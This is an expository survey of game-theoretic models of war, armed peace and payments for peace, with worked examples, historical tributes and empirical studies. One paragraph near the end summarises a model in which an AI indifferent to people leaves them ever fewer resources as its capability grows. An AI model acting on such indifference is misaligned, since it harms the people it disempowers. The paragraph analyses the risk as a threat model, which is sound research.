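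Their formula, however, treats an attacker who fails as having lost everything, although they describe the attack as repelled, with neither side taking anything from the other. If a failed attacker can go home with its remaining resources, it can also keep the payment. An attack after a transfer of T would then gain it 0.4 × (75 − T) − 5 on average, which is positive unless T is at least 62.5, but the richer side will pay no more than 35. A payment deters an attacker only if attacking puts that payment at risk, as it does for a king who stakes his realm on a decisive battle. A raider who can retreat behind a frontier keeps the payment even if the attack fails.

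How much warning a country gets also depends on its rival's reasons for hiding its strength. Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that a strong side can benefit from tactical surprise if its opponent believes it is weak. A rich country that seems peaceful and unarmed may therefore be hiding its preparations, and a poorer rival could not safely take the rich country's apparent lack of arms as a sign that it will stay out of a war.

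Beviá and Corchón also rule out a settlement once the armies are in place. They suggest some chance event would sooner or later set off the fighting. Without that assumption, two armed sides could divide the resources according to their odds of winning and reach an armed peace.

### Does an unenforceable payment work?

Rajan and Zingales (1995) reach a gloomier conclusion about bargaining under threat in *The Tyranny of Inequality*. They study two parties who interact repeatedly and cannot write contracts about every aspect of their relationship. Any deal changes how much power each will have later, so they may turn down deals that would make both richer, especially if one of them has poor opportunities to produce. Beviá and Corchón report that Rajan and Zingales offer this as a reason why truces in wars are not more common. In both models a gain makes a poor party more powerful, but in Beviá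 and Corchón's it also gives that party more to lose, because a war puts everything it owns at stake.

Noh (2018), in *More effective defense capabilities and pareto-improving resource transfers*, models economic aid from South to North Korea. In the model, the aid can leave both countries better off, even if the North spends it on weapons, as long as the South strengthens its defences at the same time. Better defences make the North's extra weapons less useful, which reduces the danger that the aid creates.

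In a laboratory experiment, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013, *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*) had 104 students at an American university compete in pairs for a prize of 60. Each student's chance of winning was proportional to their share of the pair's spending. In some sessions, one of the two could first offer the other a payment. When accepting it ruled out a contest, 68% of pairs avoided one. When the recipient could take the money and still fight, 14% of pairs avoided a contest. Theory predicted 100% and 0%, so a few people kept the peace in return for a payment even though nothing obliged them to.

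This experiment does not test Beviá and Corchón's mechanism, because recipients kept the payment whether or not they won the contest. Kimbrough and Sheremeta remark that if the payer could win the payment back, an unenforceable deal would in effect become binding. They leave it to future research to test whether people would behave that way.

### The historical tributes

Beviá and Corchón motivate their model with a list of payments for peace:

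- In 409 Rome gave Alaric 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver to end his siege.
- The eastern empire paid Attila 13,000 pounds of gold between 440 and 450.
- The emperor Justinian bought a five-year truce from the Persian king Chosroes for 5,000 pounds of gold.
- English rulers bought off Vikings in the tenth century, and the king of France gave Vikings Normandy to lift a siege of Paris.
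- In eleventh-century Spain, Christian kingdoms extorted tribute from Moorish ones. Two centuries earlier the payments had gone the other way.
- The Song dynasty in China paid the Liao and Tangut empires in gold, silk, brocade and tea.
- African peoples avoided wars by handing over slaves.

These cases show that rulers often paid for peace without a court to enforce the bargain. They are weaker evidence that the payments worked as the model describes.

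In the model, a rich side pays only if the payment is large enough to make attacking unprofitable, so a side that accepts one does not return to attack or demand more. Alaric did return after being paid, and he sacked Rome in 410. Beviá and Corchón note that rivals did not honour all of these agreements, and that an "everlasting" peace between Justinian and Chosroes lasted only ten years. A ruler who expects to face the same demand again may still pay to gain time, but the one-period model does not include that motive.

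The size of the payments is also a problem. In the example with k = 0.5 and the poorer side owning 15% of the total, the transfer is 7% of everything the two sides own. A yearly delivery of silk and tea is unlikely to change two empires' relative wealth by that much. Such a tribute could instead keep the peace because it would stop if the recipient attacked. Beviá and Corchón do not deny that reputation and repeated dealings matter, but they want an explanation that does not rely on them alone. For annual tributes, however, repeated dealings may be most of the explanation.

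The Song payments to the Liao are the best example of buying a lasting peace. A treaty of 1005 began about a century of relative peace, which ended when the Song, who were paying, broke the arrangement by allying with the Jurchen Jin dynasty against the Liao. After the Jin conquered northern China, the Song paid them tribute too. A treaty of 1141 set it at 250,000 taels of silver and 250,000 packs of silk a year, but the two were at war again in the 1160s.

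## Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model: when either side can arm and attack at once

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, a side can arm and attack in a single move while its rival, expecting peace, has no weapons. In Beviá and Corchón's model, by contrast, neither side builds weapons until one has declared war, so the victim of an attack always has time to arm.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos wanted to know when two countries can do without armies. They cite a 2015 count in which 26 of 196 countries, including Costa Rica and Iceland, had no armed forces of their own. Seven of the 26 have a treaty with a country that protects them, an arrangement that a model of two rivals cannot represent.

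### Why the side that expects peace loses

Each side divides its resources between arms and goods, and one unit of resources makes one unit of either. At the same moment, it decides whether to declare war. If neither side does, each keeps all the goods it has made. If at least one does, they fight over part of the goods:

- A fraction σ of each side's goods is safe, meaning that the enemy cannot take it. The rest is open to contest.
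- A fraction β of the safe goods survives the war.
- The contested goods survive at the lower rate β × g, where g is between 0 and 1, because fighting over goods tends to ruin more of them.
- The winner takes all the contested goods that survive, from both sides. The contest has the ratio form with m = 1.

Arms have no use in peacetime because the two sides do not bargain over anything, so a side that expects peace makes none. But as Hirshleifer objected, the ratio form lets even the smallest force defeat an unarmed rival. Garfinkel and Syropoulos treat this as a short-run commitment problem in which both sides may want peace, but neither can commit not to arm and attack while the other is defenceless.

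Suppose the two sides own 70 and 30 units, half of all goods are safe, β is 1 and g is 0.4. The table gives the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Richer side has | Poorer side has |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 70 | 30 |
| Open war, for which both arm | 40 on average | 20 on average |
| Poorer side attacks an unarmed rival | 35 | 35 |
| Richer side attacks an unarmed rival | 55 | 15 |

In a surprise attack, the poorer side keeps its 15 units of safe goods and takes the 50 units of contested goods, of which 20 survive. It ends up with 35 units, 5 more than in peace, while its rival loses 35. The richer side would lose by attacking, but it arms because it knows that its rival would gain. Open war follows, in which each side puts about 7 units into arms and both do much worse than in peace.

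Open war is always an equilibrium in this model, because a side whose rival is about to attack does best to arm and fight too. Peace is a second equilibrium if neither side would gain from a surprise attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume the two sides can talk beforehand and will settle on peace, since both prefer it.

### The share each side needs

A surprise attack requires almost no arms, so both sides' resources all go into goods. If the attacker owns R1 and the two sides together own R, the attack is worth βσR1 in safe goods and βg(1 − σ)R in captured and defended ones. Peace is worth R1. The side therefore stays at peace if

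R1 ≥ βσR1 + βg(1 − σ)R.

Moving the first term on the right to the left and dividing by R gives a condition on the side's share s of the combined resources:

s ≥ βg(1 − σ) / (1 − βσ).

Unarmed peace is possible only if both sides meet this condition. The table shows what it requires in several cases.

| Safe goods that survive (β) | Extra survival factor for contested goods (g) | Goods that are safe (σ) | Each side needs at least | Richer side may have at most |
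|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Any fraction | 40% | 1.5 times as much |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 36% | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 33% | 2.1 times |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 26% | 2.9 times |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 57% | No ratio is peaceful |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 2 times |

In the first row, where war does not damage safe goods, the attacker gains a fraction g of its rival's contested goods and loses a fraction 1 − g of its own. With g = 0.4, attacking is worthwhile if the rival is more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as rich. A larger σ shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so it doesn't change this threshold. With g above 0.5, even two equal sides would each gain from a surprise attack, and there is no ratio of resources at which peace holds.

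When β is below 1, an attacker also damages its own safe goods. Better security then helps keep the peace, because an attacker can take less and has more safe goods of its own to damage. If β is 0.5 or less, equal sides can always keep the peace.

The condition is hard to meet. With β = 0.9 and half of all goods safe, two equal sides can keep an unarmed peace only if war would destroy at least 45% of the contested goods. Losses that heavy are plausible in a long war between two armies, but the condition concerns an attack that meets no resistance. If such an attack destroyed almost nothing, the threshold would rise towards 100%, and no unarmed peace would last. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge this objection. They expect that letting destruction grow with the size of the forces would move the threshold without changing the main conclusions, but they do not work out this case.

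### Wanting peace and being able to keep it

In the models of Jackson and Morelli and of Beviá and Corchón, peace holds when neither side expects more from war than it already owns. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, peace also requires that neither side can gain from a surprise attack. If war destroys nothing (β = g = 1), a side prefers peace to open war once it holds 25% of the combined resources, whatever the value of σ, the same threshold as in Beviá and Corchón's model at k = 1. But a surprise attack would let either side keep everything it has and take all of its rival's contestable goods, so no distribution of resources gives a stable peace.

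Destruction lowers both thresholds, but a gap remains between them. In the earlier example with β = 1, g = 0.4 and half of all goods safe, a side prefers peace to open war if it holds at least 10% of the total, but peace is stable only if each side holds at least 40%. A poorer side with a share between 10% and 40% goes to war, although both sides would prefer peace. If neither side is constrained in an open war, the share needed to keep the peace is four times the share needed to prefer it. The ratio can be higher when the poorer side is constrained. For example, if no goods are safe and war destroys three quarters of them, a side with at least 4% prefers peace, but each side needs at least 25% to keep it.

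### Why decisiveness drops out

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, the exponent m has no effect on the threshold for unarmed peace, though it decides who attacks in Jackson and Morelli's model and sets the limit of coexistence in Hirshleifer's. An attacker facing an unarmed rival wins with probability e1^m/(e1^m + 0), which is 1 for any positive m. The exponent still affects how heavily the two sides arm for an open war, and so how much they lose when peace fails.

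Tembine (2024), in *Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives*, uses the same set-up for any number of sides and proves that the threshold does not depend on m. It also does not depend on the sides' attitudes to risk, because an attack that is certain to succeed carries no risk. The poorest side must hold the threshold share of total resources, which becomes harder as the number of sides grows. With β = 0.9, g = 0.4 and half of all goods safe, three equal sides can keep an unarmed peace but four cannot.

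That result assumes that one attacker with a tiny force defeats all the others at once and takes all their contested goods, which is much less plausible for ten armed bands than for two neighbours. Tembine also states a theorem that a large number of sides deters conflict, which contradicts the first result. In the proof, the attacker's chance of winning falls to zero as the number of sides grows, but an attacker whose rivals are all unarmed is certain to win.

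Tembine uses the threshold to explain why truces in Mali and its neighbours do not last, arguing that war is likely to return unless the poorest group has enough to lose. The paper does not estimate β, g or σ for the region. The assumption that everyone who expects peace is unarmed also fits Mali badly, since the paper describes a country full of militias, jihadist groups and arms dealers who supply villages on credit. The poorest groups there may well have little to lose from fighting, but this formula cannot be used to calculate how much they would need for peace to last.

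### When a transfer can help

As in Beviá and Corchón's model, the richer side can give resources to the poorer side before they choose between war and peace. In the example with 70 and 30 units, a transfer of 10 brings the poorer side up to the required 40. The richer side is better off because it keeps 60 instead of the 40 it would expect from open war.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that such transfers cannot help when war destroys too little for two equal sides to keep the peace. Each side would then need more than half of the combined resources, so any transfer would leave at least one side below the threshold. Destroying some of the richer side's resources instead would fail for the same reason.

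The richer side may also find the transfer too large to be worth making. This is more likely when most goods are safe, because the richer side then has less to lose in a war. Suppose β = 1 and g = 0.4 as before, but 80% of all goods are safe and the two sides own 80 and 20 units.

| Outcome | Richer side has | Poorer side has |
|---|---|---|
| Peace without a transfer | 80 | 20 |
| Open war | 66 on average | 18 on average |
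| Peace after a transfer of 20 | 60 | 40 |

A surprise attack would give the poorer side 24, so peace without a transfer does not hold. The transfer would have to be 20, because security does not change the 40% threshold when β is 1. The richer side prefers open war to giving up that much. Both sides end up with less than they started with, although each wanted only an assurance that the other would not attack. A binding treaty to stay unarmed would have let both keep what they had.

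With 80% of goods safe, a transfer prevents war only if the poorer side already has at least 27.5% of the combined resources. With half of all goods safe, the poorer side needs only about 2%, and with no safe goods a transfer always prevents war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos show that making more goods safe can weaken transfers in this way only if β is above two thirds. When β is below 1, the effect can also reverse. At β = 0.9 and g = 0.5, transfers can prevent every war if less than about a quarter or more than about 97% of all goods are safe, but not in between.

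Policies that protect property, such as better policing of a border region, therefore do not always make aid a better way to keep the peace. But they widen the range of resource ratios at which peace holds without aid, unless β is 1, in which case the range stays the same.

### Weapons already in stock

A country rarely faces an unarmed rival, so Garfinkel and Syropoulos let each side start with a free stock of arms in proportion to its resources. An attacker can add to its stock, but a tiny extra force is no longer enough to win.

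Small stocks of arms allow peace at much more unequal resource ratios. With β = 1, g = 0.4 and half of all goods safe, each side needs 40% of the combined resources for peace to hold when neither has any arms in stock. If each side's stock equals a tenth of its resources, this falls to about 11%. In that case, a side with 20 of the 100 units would do best to add about 6 units of arms before attacking. It would then have an even chance of victory and an expected 16 units, which is less than the 20 it has, so it stays at peace. If stocks equal a quarter of resources or more, neither side attacks at any ratio.

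Existing arms also answer part of the objection about bloodless seizures, because an attack that meets armed resistance is likely to be destructive. The attacker is also no longer certain to win, so m matters again. But the model takes the stocks as given. If the sides could choose them, each would want to cut its stock, which is useless in peacetime, and its rival would then be tempted to attack. Garfinkel and Syropoulos expect the sides would then choose their stocks at random, as they do in later work by Jackson and Morelli.

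If war destroys nothing, arms stocks large enough to deter an attack give each side the same payoff in peace as in war, so deterrence gains them nothing.

### Trade, diminishing returns and a visible build-up

Garfinkel and Syropoulos also ask whether peace could last if war destroyed nothing but hurt both sides in some other way. In one version, each side makes a different good and they can trade only in peacetime, so an attacker gives up the gains from trade. This can keep equal sides at peace, but only if most of their output is already secure. At least 83% must be secure if the goods are fairly poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 2), and at least 91% if they are close substitutes (an elasticity of 5). The threshold never falls below 75%, however much the two sides need each other's goods. Trade therefore gives little protection to countries whose property is insecure. Trade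 does more to preserve peace in a later model by the same two economists, in which the rivals trade and bargain over many periods.

Diminishing returns in production also help keep the peace, by allowing a larger gap in resources. If output rises only with the square root of the resources used, the poorer side makes more per unit than the richer one, so it has more to lose from an attack and relatively less to capture. With β = 1 and g = 0.4, the share of resources each side needs for peace falls from 40% to 31%, so the richer side can have 2.25 times as much as the poorer one instead of 1.5 times. The limit on g stays the same, because two equal sides produce equal amounts whatever the returns are.

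In the last variation, the two sides first choose their arms, then see what the other has built, and then choose between war and peace. An unarmed peace that was stable before remains stable, but seeing the rival's arms does not stabilize one that was unstable, because a side that discovers its rival's weapons can no longer build its own.

The visible build-up can make war less certain, however. In the example with 70 and 30 units, each side puts about 7 units into arms when it expects war. Once both have armed, the poorer side would have 23 units in peace and 20 in war, and the richer side 63 and 40, so both would rather not fight. But if they expect peace, neither has a reason to arm, and being unarmed leaves a side open to attack. No fixed plan is best for both sides, and Garfinkel and Syropoulos think they would choose at random. If the poorer side has less than about 24% of the total,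 it still wants to fight after both have armed, so war is certain again.

### Why a richer country might attack

When both sides' goods are equally secure, the poorer side always gains more from a surprise attack than the richer side. Garfinkel and Syropoulos note that a larger country could become the aggressor if its own output were much safer than its rival's, and give Russia and Ukraine as an example. They wrote this in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, and left the analysis to future research.

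Suppose, for example, that β is 1, g is 0.4, and the two countries own 70 and 30 units. The larger country has 90% of its goods safe and the smaller one has 50%. The larger country gains by attacking, because it captures 0.4 × 15 = 6 units and loses 0.6 × 7 = 4.2. The smaller country would capture 2.8 and lose 9, so it does not attack. If both countries had half of their goods safe, the smaller one would attack and the larger one would not.

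Security of this kind might come from distance, size or a nuclear deterrent. A large country with these advantages risks little at home when it attacks, even if the war ruins most of what it fights over. Other models explain the same attack by greater weapon skill or by a ruler who keeps most of the gains, and the example of Russia and Ukraine does not distinguish between these explanations.

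## Powell's model: peace when shares of goods match shares of strength

In the models so far, the danger of conflict depends on how unequal the two sides' resources are, and the models differ on which ratios are safe. Political scientists have long had a similar debate over whether two states are more likely to stay at peace when their power is about equal or when one is much stronger.

Preponderance theorists think that a large advantage in power keeps the peace. A. F. K. Organski argued that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, while its weak rival would be foolish to resist. If the two are evenly matched, each can believe it has a good chance of winning, so both may be willing to fight.

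The balance-of-power school thinks that equal power restrains every state. Arnold Wolfers considered equality safer in the long run than dominance by any one state, even one with a peaceful reputation. Some of the school's members extended this claim to a world of only two states. Quincy Wright expected great instability in such a world unless the two were nearly equal or their frontier was wide or hard to cross.

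Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, points out that each school stresses one of two opposing effects. As a state weakens, it becomes more likely to accept any given demand, as Organski stresses, but its rival also demands more, as the balance school stresses. Powell built a model to find out which effect is stronger.

### One offer, and a cost that only one side knows

Two states bargain over a territory. State 1 holds a share q of it and state 2 holds the rest. They take turns proposing a new division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counteroffer, or attack. The winner of a war takes the whole territory. State 1 wins with probability p, which both states know and which does not depend on who attacks first. War also costs each state something, but neither knows the other's cost.

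Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from war, after costs, than it already has. As under Jackson and Morelli's attack rule, at most one of the two states can be dissatisfied. If both are satisfied, neither can credibly threaten war, and the division of goods stays the same.

Suppose state 1 holds 30% of the territory and has an even chance of winning a war. If state 2 knows that war would cost state 1 the equivalent of 5% of the territory, it will offer 45%, which is what state 1 expects from fighting. State 2 keeps 55%, more than it expects from war. When costs are known, the states therefore never fight, whatever their relative strength.

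Powell shows that when state 2 does not know state 1's cost of fighting, the bargaining comes down to a single offer. A dissatisfied state 1 gains nothing by making a counterproposal, because state 2 never concedes more than is needed to satisfy the toughest opponent it thinks it may face. If state 1 rejects an offer and does not attack, state 2 concludes that state 1 is unwilling to fight and concedes nothing. So a dissatisfied state 1 either accepts the first offer or goes to war, and a satisfied one accepts anything better than what it has.

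In one example, Powell assumes that each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. If state 1 holds 30% of the territory and would win a war with probability 0.3, it cannot gain from war even if fighting costs it nothing. State 2, which holds 70% and would win with probability 0.7, cannot gain either, so the probability of war is zero even though state 2 is more than twice as strong.

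If state 1's chance of winning rises to 0.5 while its share stays at 30%, it gains from war when its cost of fighting is below 20% of the territory. The risk of an attack is therefore 20% if state 2 offers nothing extra, and each percentage point that state 2 offers lowers the risk by one point. Four times out of five, state 1 would have kept the peace without the first extra point, so state 2 loses an average of 0.8 points by offering it. In return, state 2 has a one in a hundred chance of preventing a war in which it would lose an average of 20 points plus its own cost of fighting. The offer is worth making only if state 2's cost of fighting is above 60 points. A state 2 with a cost of 80 raises state 1's share to 40%, which halves the risk of war to 10%, while one with a cost of 50 offers nothing. Averaged over all the costs that state 2 might have, the probability of war is 16%.

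In general, if g is the gap between p and q in either direction, the probability of war is

g − g²

as long as g is at most 0.5. For wider gaps it stays at 25%. The first term is the risk of an attack if the satisfied state offers nothing, and the second is the amount by which its offers reduce that risk. The table gives the probability of war for three divisions of the territory.

| State 1's chance of winning | State 1 holds 30% | State 1 holds 50% | State 1 holds 90% |
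|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 24% | 0% |

The balance school is right in the middle column, where the states share the territory equally. In the other two, war is least likely when power is divided as unevenly as the land. The preponderance school expects war to be most likely when power is equal, which is not true in any column. Powell notes that the result resembles Robert Gilpin's explanation of wars between great powers, in which the victor of the last war imposes a settlement that later stops matching the states' strength.

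### What the result depends on

When each state's share of goods matches its share of strength, peace holds whatever the states believe about the costs of war, provided that neither enjoys gambling. If war has some minimum cost, peace also holds within a margin around the exact match. For example, a state with 30% of the territory and an even chance of winning would never attack if war were sure to cost it the equivalent of at least 20% of the territory.

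The rest of the curve depends on Powell's choice of numbers. If both states knew that neither side's losses from fighting could exceed the value of a fifth of the territory, the same calculation would give the 25% risk of war for any gap above 0.1.

The old division matters because a state in Powell's model cannot seize land and leave the other state to decide whether to fight for it. James Fearon had earlier studied a state that does this, and found that the probability of war did not depend on the distribution of power. The seizure replaces the old division, so the state that makes it chooses how large a gap to create between shares of land and shares of strength.

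Powell also assumes that land does not make its owner stronger. A concession therefore narrows the gap between shares of goods and shares of strength without changing p, whereas the difficulty with a transfer in Beviá and Corchón's model is that the poorer side can use it to arm. War breaks out in Powell's model because state 2 cannot tell how much to concede, so the cause is private information, not a commitment problem. Powell leaves power that shifts over time for later work.

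### The contest models in the same terms

In the contest models, each side fights with the resources it owns, so the contest function determines the gap between its share of resources and its strength, meaning its chance of winning. If both sides commit everything and m = 1, there is no gap at any resource ratio. With any other m, there is a gap unless the two sides have equal resources.

| Poorer side's share | Chance of winning, m = 0.5 | Gap in points | Chance of winning, m = 2 | Gap in points |
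|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 1% | 9 |
| 20% | 33% | 13 | 6% | 14 |
| 30% | 40% | 10 | 16% | 14 |
| 40% | 45% | 5 | 31% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The poorer side owns less than it could win by fighting when decisiveness (m) is 0.5, and the richer side does when m is 2. Decisiveness therefore determines who attacks in Jackson and Morelli's model. A difference in weapon skill also makes shares of goods differ from shares of strength.

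In Jackson and Morelli's model, war costs the attacker a fraction of its own wealth, so a country considers the ratio of its chance of winning to its share. At m = 0.5, this makes the poorest countries the most eager to fight. Powell measures costs against the whole territory, so only the difference between a side's chance of winning and its share matters. A side with 1% of the resources has a 9% chance of winning at m = 0.5, which is nine times its share, but the difference is only 8 points, and a modest cost of war would cancel it.

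In Beviá and Corchón's model, shares of goods and shares of strength can differ even at m = 1, because the richer side does not commit all its resources. Surprise attacks make a match impossible. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, each side is certain to win if it strikes first, and no division can give both sides everything, so peace depends on how much war destroys.

### Measuring the mismatch

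Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, describe the gap as one between military power and political power. Military power is a side's chance of winning a war, and political power is the share of resources it gets in peacetime under existing institutions, for example through its votes or its control of government bodies. Institutions change slowly, so a side's political power can stop matching its military power.

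In the simplest version of the model, the sides cannot bargain. Both know what a war would cost, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of what is at stake. The under-represented side attacks if the cost is less than the mismatch, so the probability of war equals the mismatch. A side with 30% of the political power and a 50% chance of winning has a mismatch of 20 percentage points, so the probability of war is 20%, compared with 16% when Powell's states could make offers.

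The rule becomes less exact when the sides look ahead, because a war also changes the power they will have later. Suppose one side has 80% of both kinds of power, and each kind shifts by 10 points towards the winner of a war. The stronger side wins four times out of five, so its expected share after a war is 86%. It gains from attacking if the war costs less than 6% of what is at stake in one period, even though its shares of the two kinds of power match. This incentive disappears only when both kinds of power are split evenly. Bargaining in each period does not remove it, because the sides cannot sign a binding agreement about the power that a war would have shifted.

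Herrera and colleagues compared the theory with data on 325 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1960 to 2011. They measured military power by a country's share of the pair's troops and political power by its share of the pair's GDP. A larger mismatch between the two shares went with more new conflicts. The estimated odds of a new conflict were 8 to 12 times higher at the largest possible mismatch than at none, depending on the controls, but most pairs are far from that extreme. Without controls, the estimated chance that a conflict starts in a given year is about 5% with no mismatch and about 7% with a mismatch of 20 percentage points.

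An earlier version of the paper, Herrera and colleagues (2019), covered 273 pairs up to 2006 and found an odds ratio of only 4.5, which fell to 2.7 after allowing for alliances, rivalries and similar factors. The link has the expected sign in both versions, but its size is uncertain. Herrera and colleagues present it as a correlation and leave the question of cause for later. One reason for caution is that a country that expects a war recruits soldiers, which raises its share of the troops before fighting starts. GDP is also a rough measure of what a country receives in peacetime, since neighbours seldom dispute all of each other's output.

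Evidence from civil wars fits the theory more closely, because ethnic groups within a country compete for shares of the same government. *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict* (Morelli, Ogliari and Hong, 2022) studies groups in Africa and the Middle East between 1992 and 2012. It measures political power by an existing ranking of each group's access to government and, in 14 African countries, by the group's number of cabinet seats. It measures military power with a machine-learning model, trained on past conflicts, that predicts each group's chance of beating the government. The training data count the side with fewer deaths relative to its population as the winner, a rule that was right 82% of the time where it could be checked against recorded outcomes.

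Groups with a large mismatch were about 30% more likely to fight their government. Small mismatches made no difference, as one would expect if the losses from war outweigh a small gain. Morelli and colleagues conclude that proportional elections do not always secure peace. A group with 30% of the voters may get 30% of the political power, but if its chance of winning a war is much higher than 30%, it still has a reason to fight.

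### When strength can change after the deal

Powell's states know their odds of winning a war but not each other's costs of fighting. In Taylor's *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024), the uncertainty is about strength. A government offers rebels a share of the country's resources. A shock then makes the rebels stronger or weaker, perhaps because a neighbouring state starts to help them or fewer supporters turn up than they expected. Both sides see the new odds, but they cannot renegotiate, so each must either accept the original offer or fight.

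An offer guarantees peace only if the rebels would accept it at their strongest and the government would still honour it when the rebels are at their weakest. For example, if a war would destroy 30% of the resources, the two sides start out equal, and a shock can shift the odds to at most 2.5 to 1 either way, each side has at best a 71% chance of winning. At that point it expects 71% of the remaining 70% from war, or half of the original resources, so an equal split is just enough for both. If larger shocks are possible, the two sides' demands add up to more than the total, and no offer can rule out war.

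Peace can survive more uncertainty when the government is stronger. If the government starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, some offer can guarantee peace as long as the shock multiplies or divides the rebels' odds by no more than about 3.8. This gives some support to Organski's side of the old dispute, provided that resources are divided as unequally as strength.

The government may still prefer to take a risk. The table continues the example with odds of 4 to 1, assuming that the logarithm of the shock is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

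| Largest shock to the rebels' odds | Offer that guarantees peace | Government's best offer | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| 2.4 times | 26% | 26% | 0% |
| 3.5 times | 33% | 23% | 23% |

At first, more uncertainty brings the rebels a better offer, because the government has to satisfy them at their strongest. Above about 2.5 times, the government would have to give up too much to do this, so it offers less and accepts that unusually strong rebels will attack. Taylor concludes that monitoring weapons helps to keep the peace, but only until uncertainty is low enough that the government chooses to guarantee peace anyway. The result depends heavily on the ban on renegotiation. If the two sides could bargain again after the shock, both would know the new odds and could agree on a division they both prefer to a destructive war.

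### Countries that care about doing better than others

Because war is costly, there is a range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, argue that this range may be narrower in practice. They suppose that governments copy the decision rules of countries that have done well, so a rule spreads if it makes its users richer than others, even if they end up poorer than they could have been.

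In their model, each of two countries compares a proposed peaceful share with what it would expect to gain from a contest. Each chooses its effort in the contest, and that effort is lost. The contest has the ratio form with m = 1. A country with a fraction b of the pair's fighting strength wins with probability b and spends b(1 − b), so war is worth b² to it. If it cares only about its own wealth, it accepts any share of at least b². Two equally strong countries would each accept a quarter, so any split between 25–75 and 75–25 is peaceful.

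If n countries take part in the process of imitation, the smallest share that a country accepts rises to

b × (1 + (n − 2)b) / (n − 1).

With four countries, two equally strong rivals each insist on at least a third of the goods. The state in the earlier example, with 30% of the goods and an even chance of winning, therefore fights, though it would accept its share if it cared only about its own wealth. When there are only two countries, each demands a share equal to its chance of winning, and any other division leads to war. Fighting costs both the same, so a country with a smaller share can improve its position relative to its rival by going to war, even though it ends up poorer.

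The effect fades as the number of countries grows, because harming one rival does little for a country's standing among many. With ten countries, equal rivals accept 28%, close to the original 25%. The result matters most for small, closed groups of states. Konrad and Morath suggest the Italian city states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries as an example. The model does not test whether governments imitate one another in this way, which remains an open question.

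### Peace that leaves the weaker side worse off

A division that matches the two sides' strength can be peaceful and still give the weaker side less than it had before the two met. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this idea to people and AI systems. In the model, the two sides divide a stock of resources, and bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. An AI that does not care about people leaves them resources only because it needs what they supply or because they can damage it. If it could produce 80% of its output without them, and they could destroy 5% of what it could make, it would leave them less than 25% of the resources. If they need more than that to live as well as they did before AI, they end up worse off without any war. Once the AI no longer needs people and they can no longer damage it,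 they keep their old standard of living only if it values their welfare, and it must do so almost perfectly if its own goals are insatiable. Mohseni assumes rather than derives that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what the systems produce. Mohseni also accepts that people would lose nothing if an AI that no longer needed them left what they have alone.

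## Peace kept by arms over many periods

In Powell's bargaining model, each state's strength is fixed and costs nothing to maintain. But most states have to pay for their armies every year, so an armed peace uses up resources for as long as it lasts, whereas a state that wins a war outright may never need to arm again.

Economists compare present and future payoffs with a discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. At a discount factor of 0.5, a unit next period is worth half a unit now, and all later periods together count as much as the present one. The closer the factor is to 1, the more a state cares about the future.

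### Deterrence when rivals take turns

Three years before his bargaining model, Powell studied the cost of arms in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993). In the 1993 model, two states take turns dividing their resources between arms and consumption, and each can attack on its turn. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, explain why this leads to peace. Each state knows that its rival can respond before it can adjust its own arms again, so it builds enough to make an attack unprofitable, and the result is a lasting stalemate.

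An example simpler than Powell's model shows roughly how many resources deterrence takes. Two states each own 50 units per period, m is 1 and the discount factor is 0.5. War permanently destroys 30% of their combined resources. From the next period on, the winner collects the remaining 70 units every period and needs no arms, while the loser has nothing.

Suppose each state keeps 3 units of arms. An attacker's best choice would be to build 11.5 units, giving it a 79% chance of winning. It would then consume 38.5 units now and expect 55.5 from the future, for a total of 94. Peace is also worth 94, with 47 now and 47 from the future, so neither state gains by attacking. If either had fewer than 3 units, the other would attack.

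Unequal states need more arms in total. The table gives the least that deters both sides when they own 100 units between them.

| Richer and poorer state own | Richer state's arms | Poorer state's arms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 60 and 40 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 70 and 30 | 10.5 | 1.9 |
| 75 and 25 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The richer state has to arm more to deter its rival, which has less to lose. But the more the richer state spends on arms, the less peace is worth to it. When the two states' resources are 75 and 25, no combination of army sizes makes both prefer peace.

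Deterrence can also fail between equals. If war destroyed less than a quarter of the resources in this example, no level of arms would keep the peace. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, credit Powell with the point that deterring a rival may use up more resources than fighting it, and that war can follow.

### When both arm at the same moment

In Jackson and Morelli's model, two countries choose their arms simultaneously, then each sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose arms again in the next period. If they fight, the winner gains part of the loser's future output and the game ends.

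With this timing the stalemate does not last. In the example with 3 units on each side, one state could halve its arms without provoking an attack, because its rival would see the cut only after building its own 3 units. The rival would then win a war two times in three, and that chance of 70 units a period is worth 46.7, slightly less than the 47 it has in peace. Both states therefore have a reason to cut their arms. But once both have done so, either would gain by arming heavily and attacking, so no level of arms is steady.

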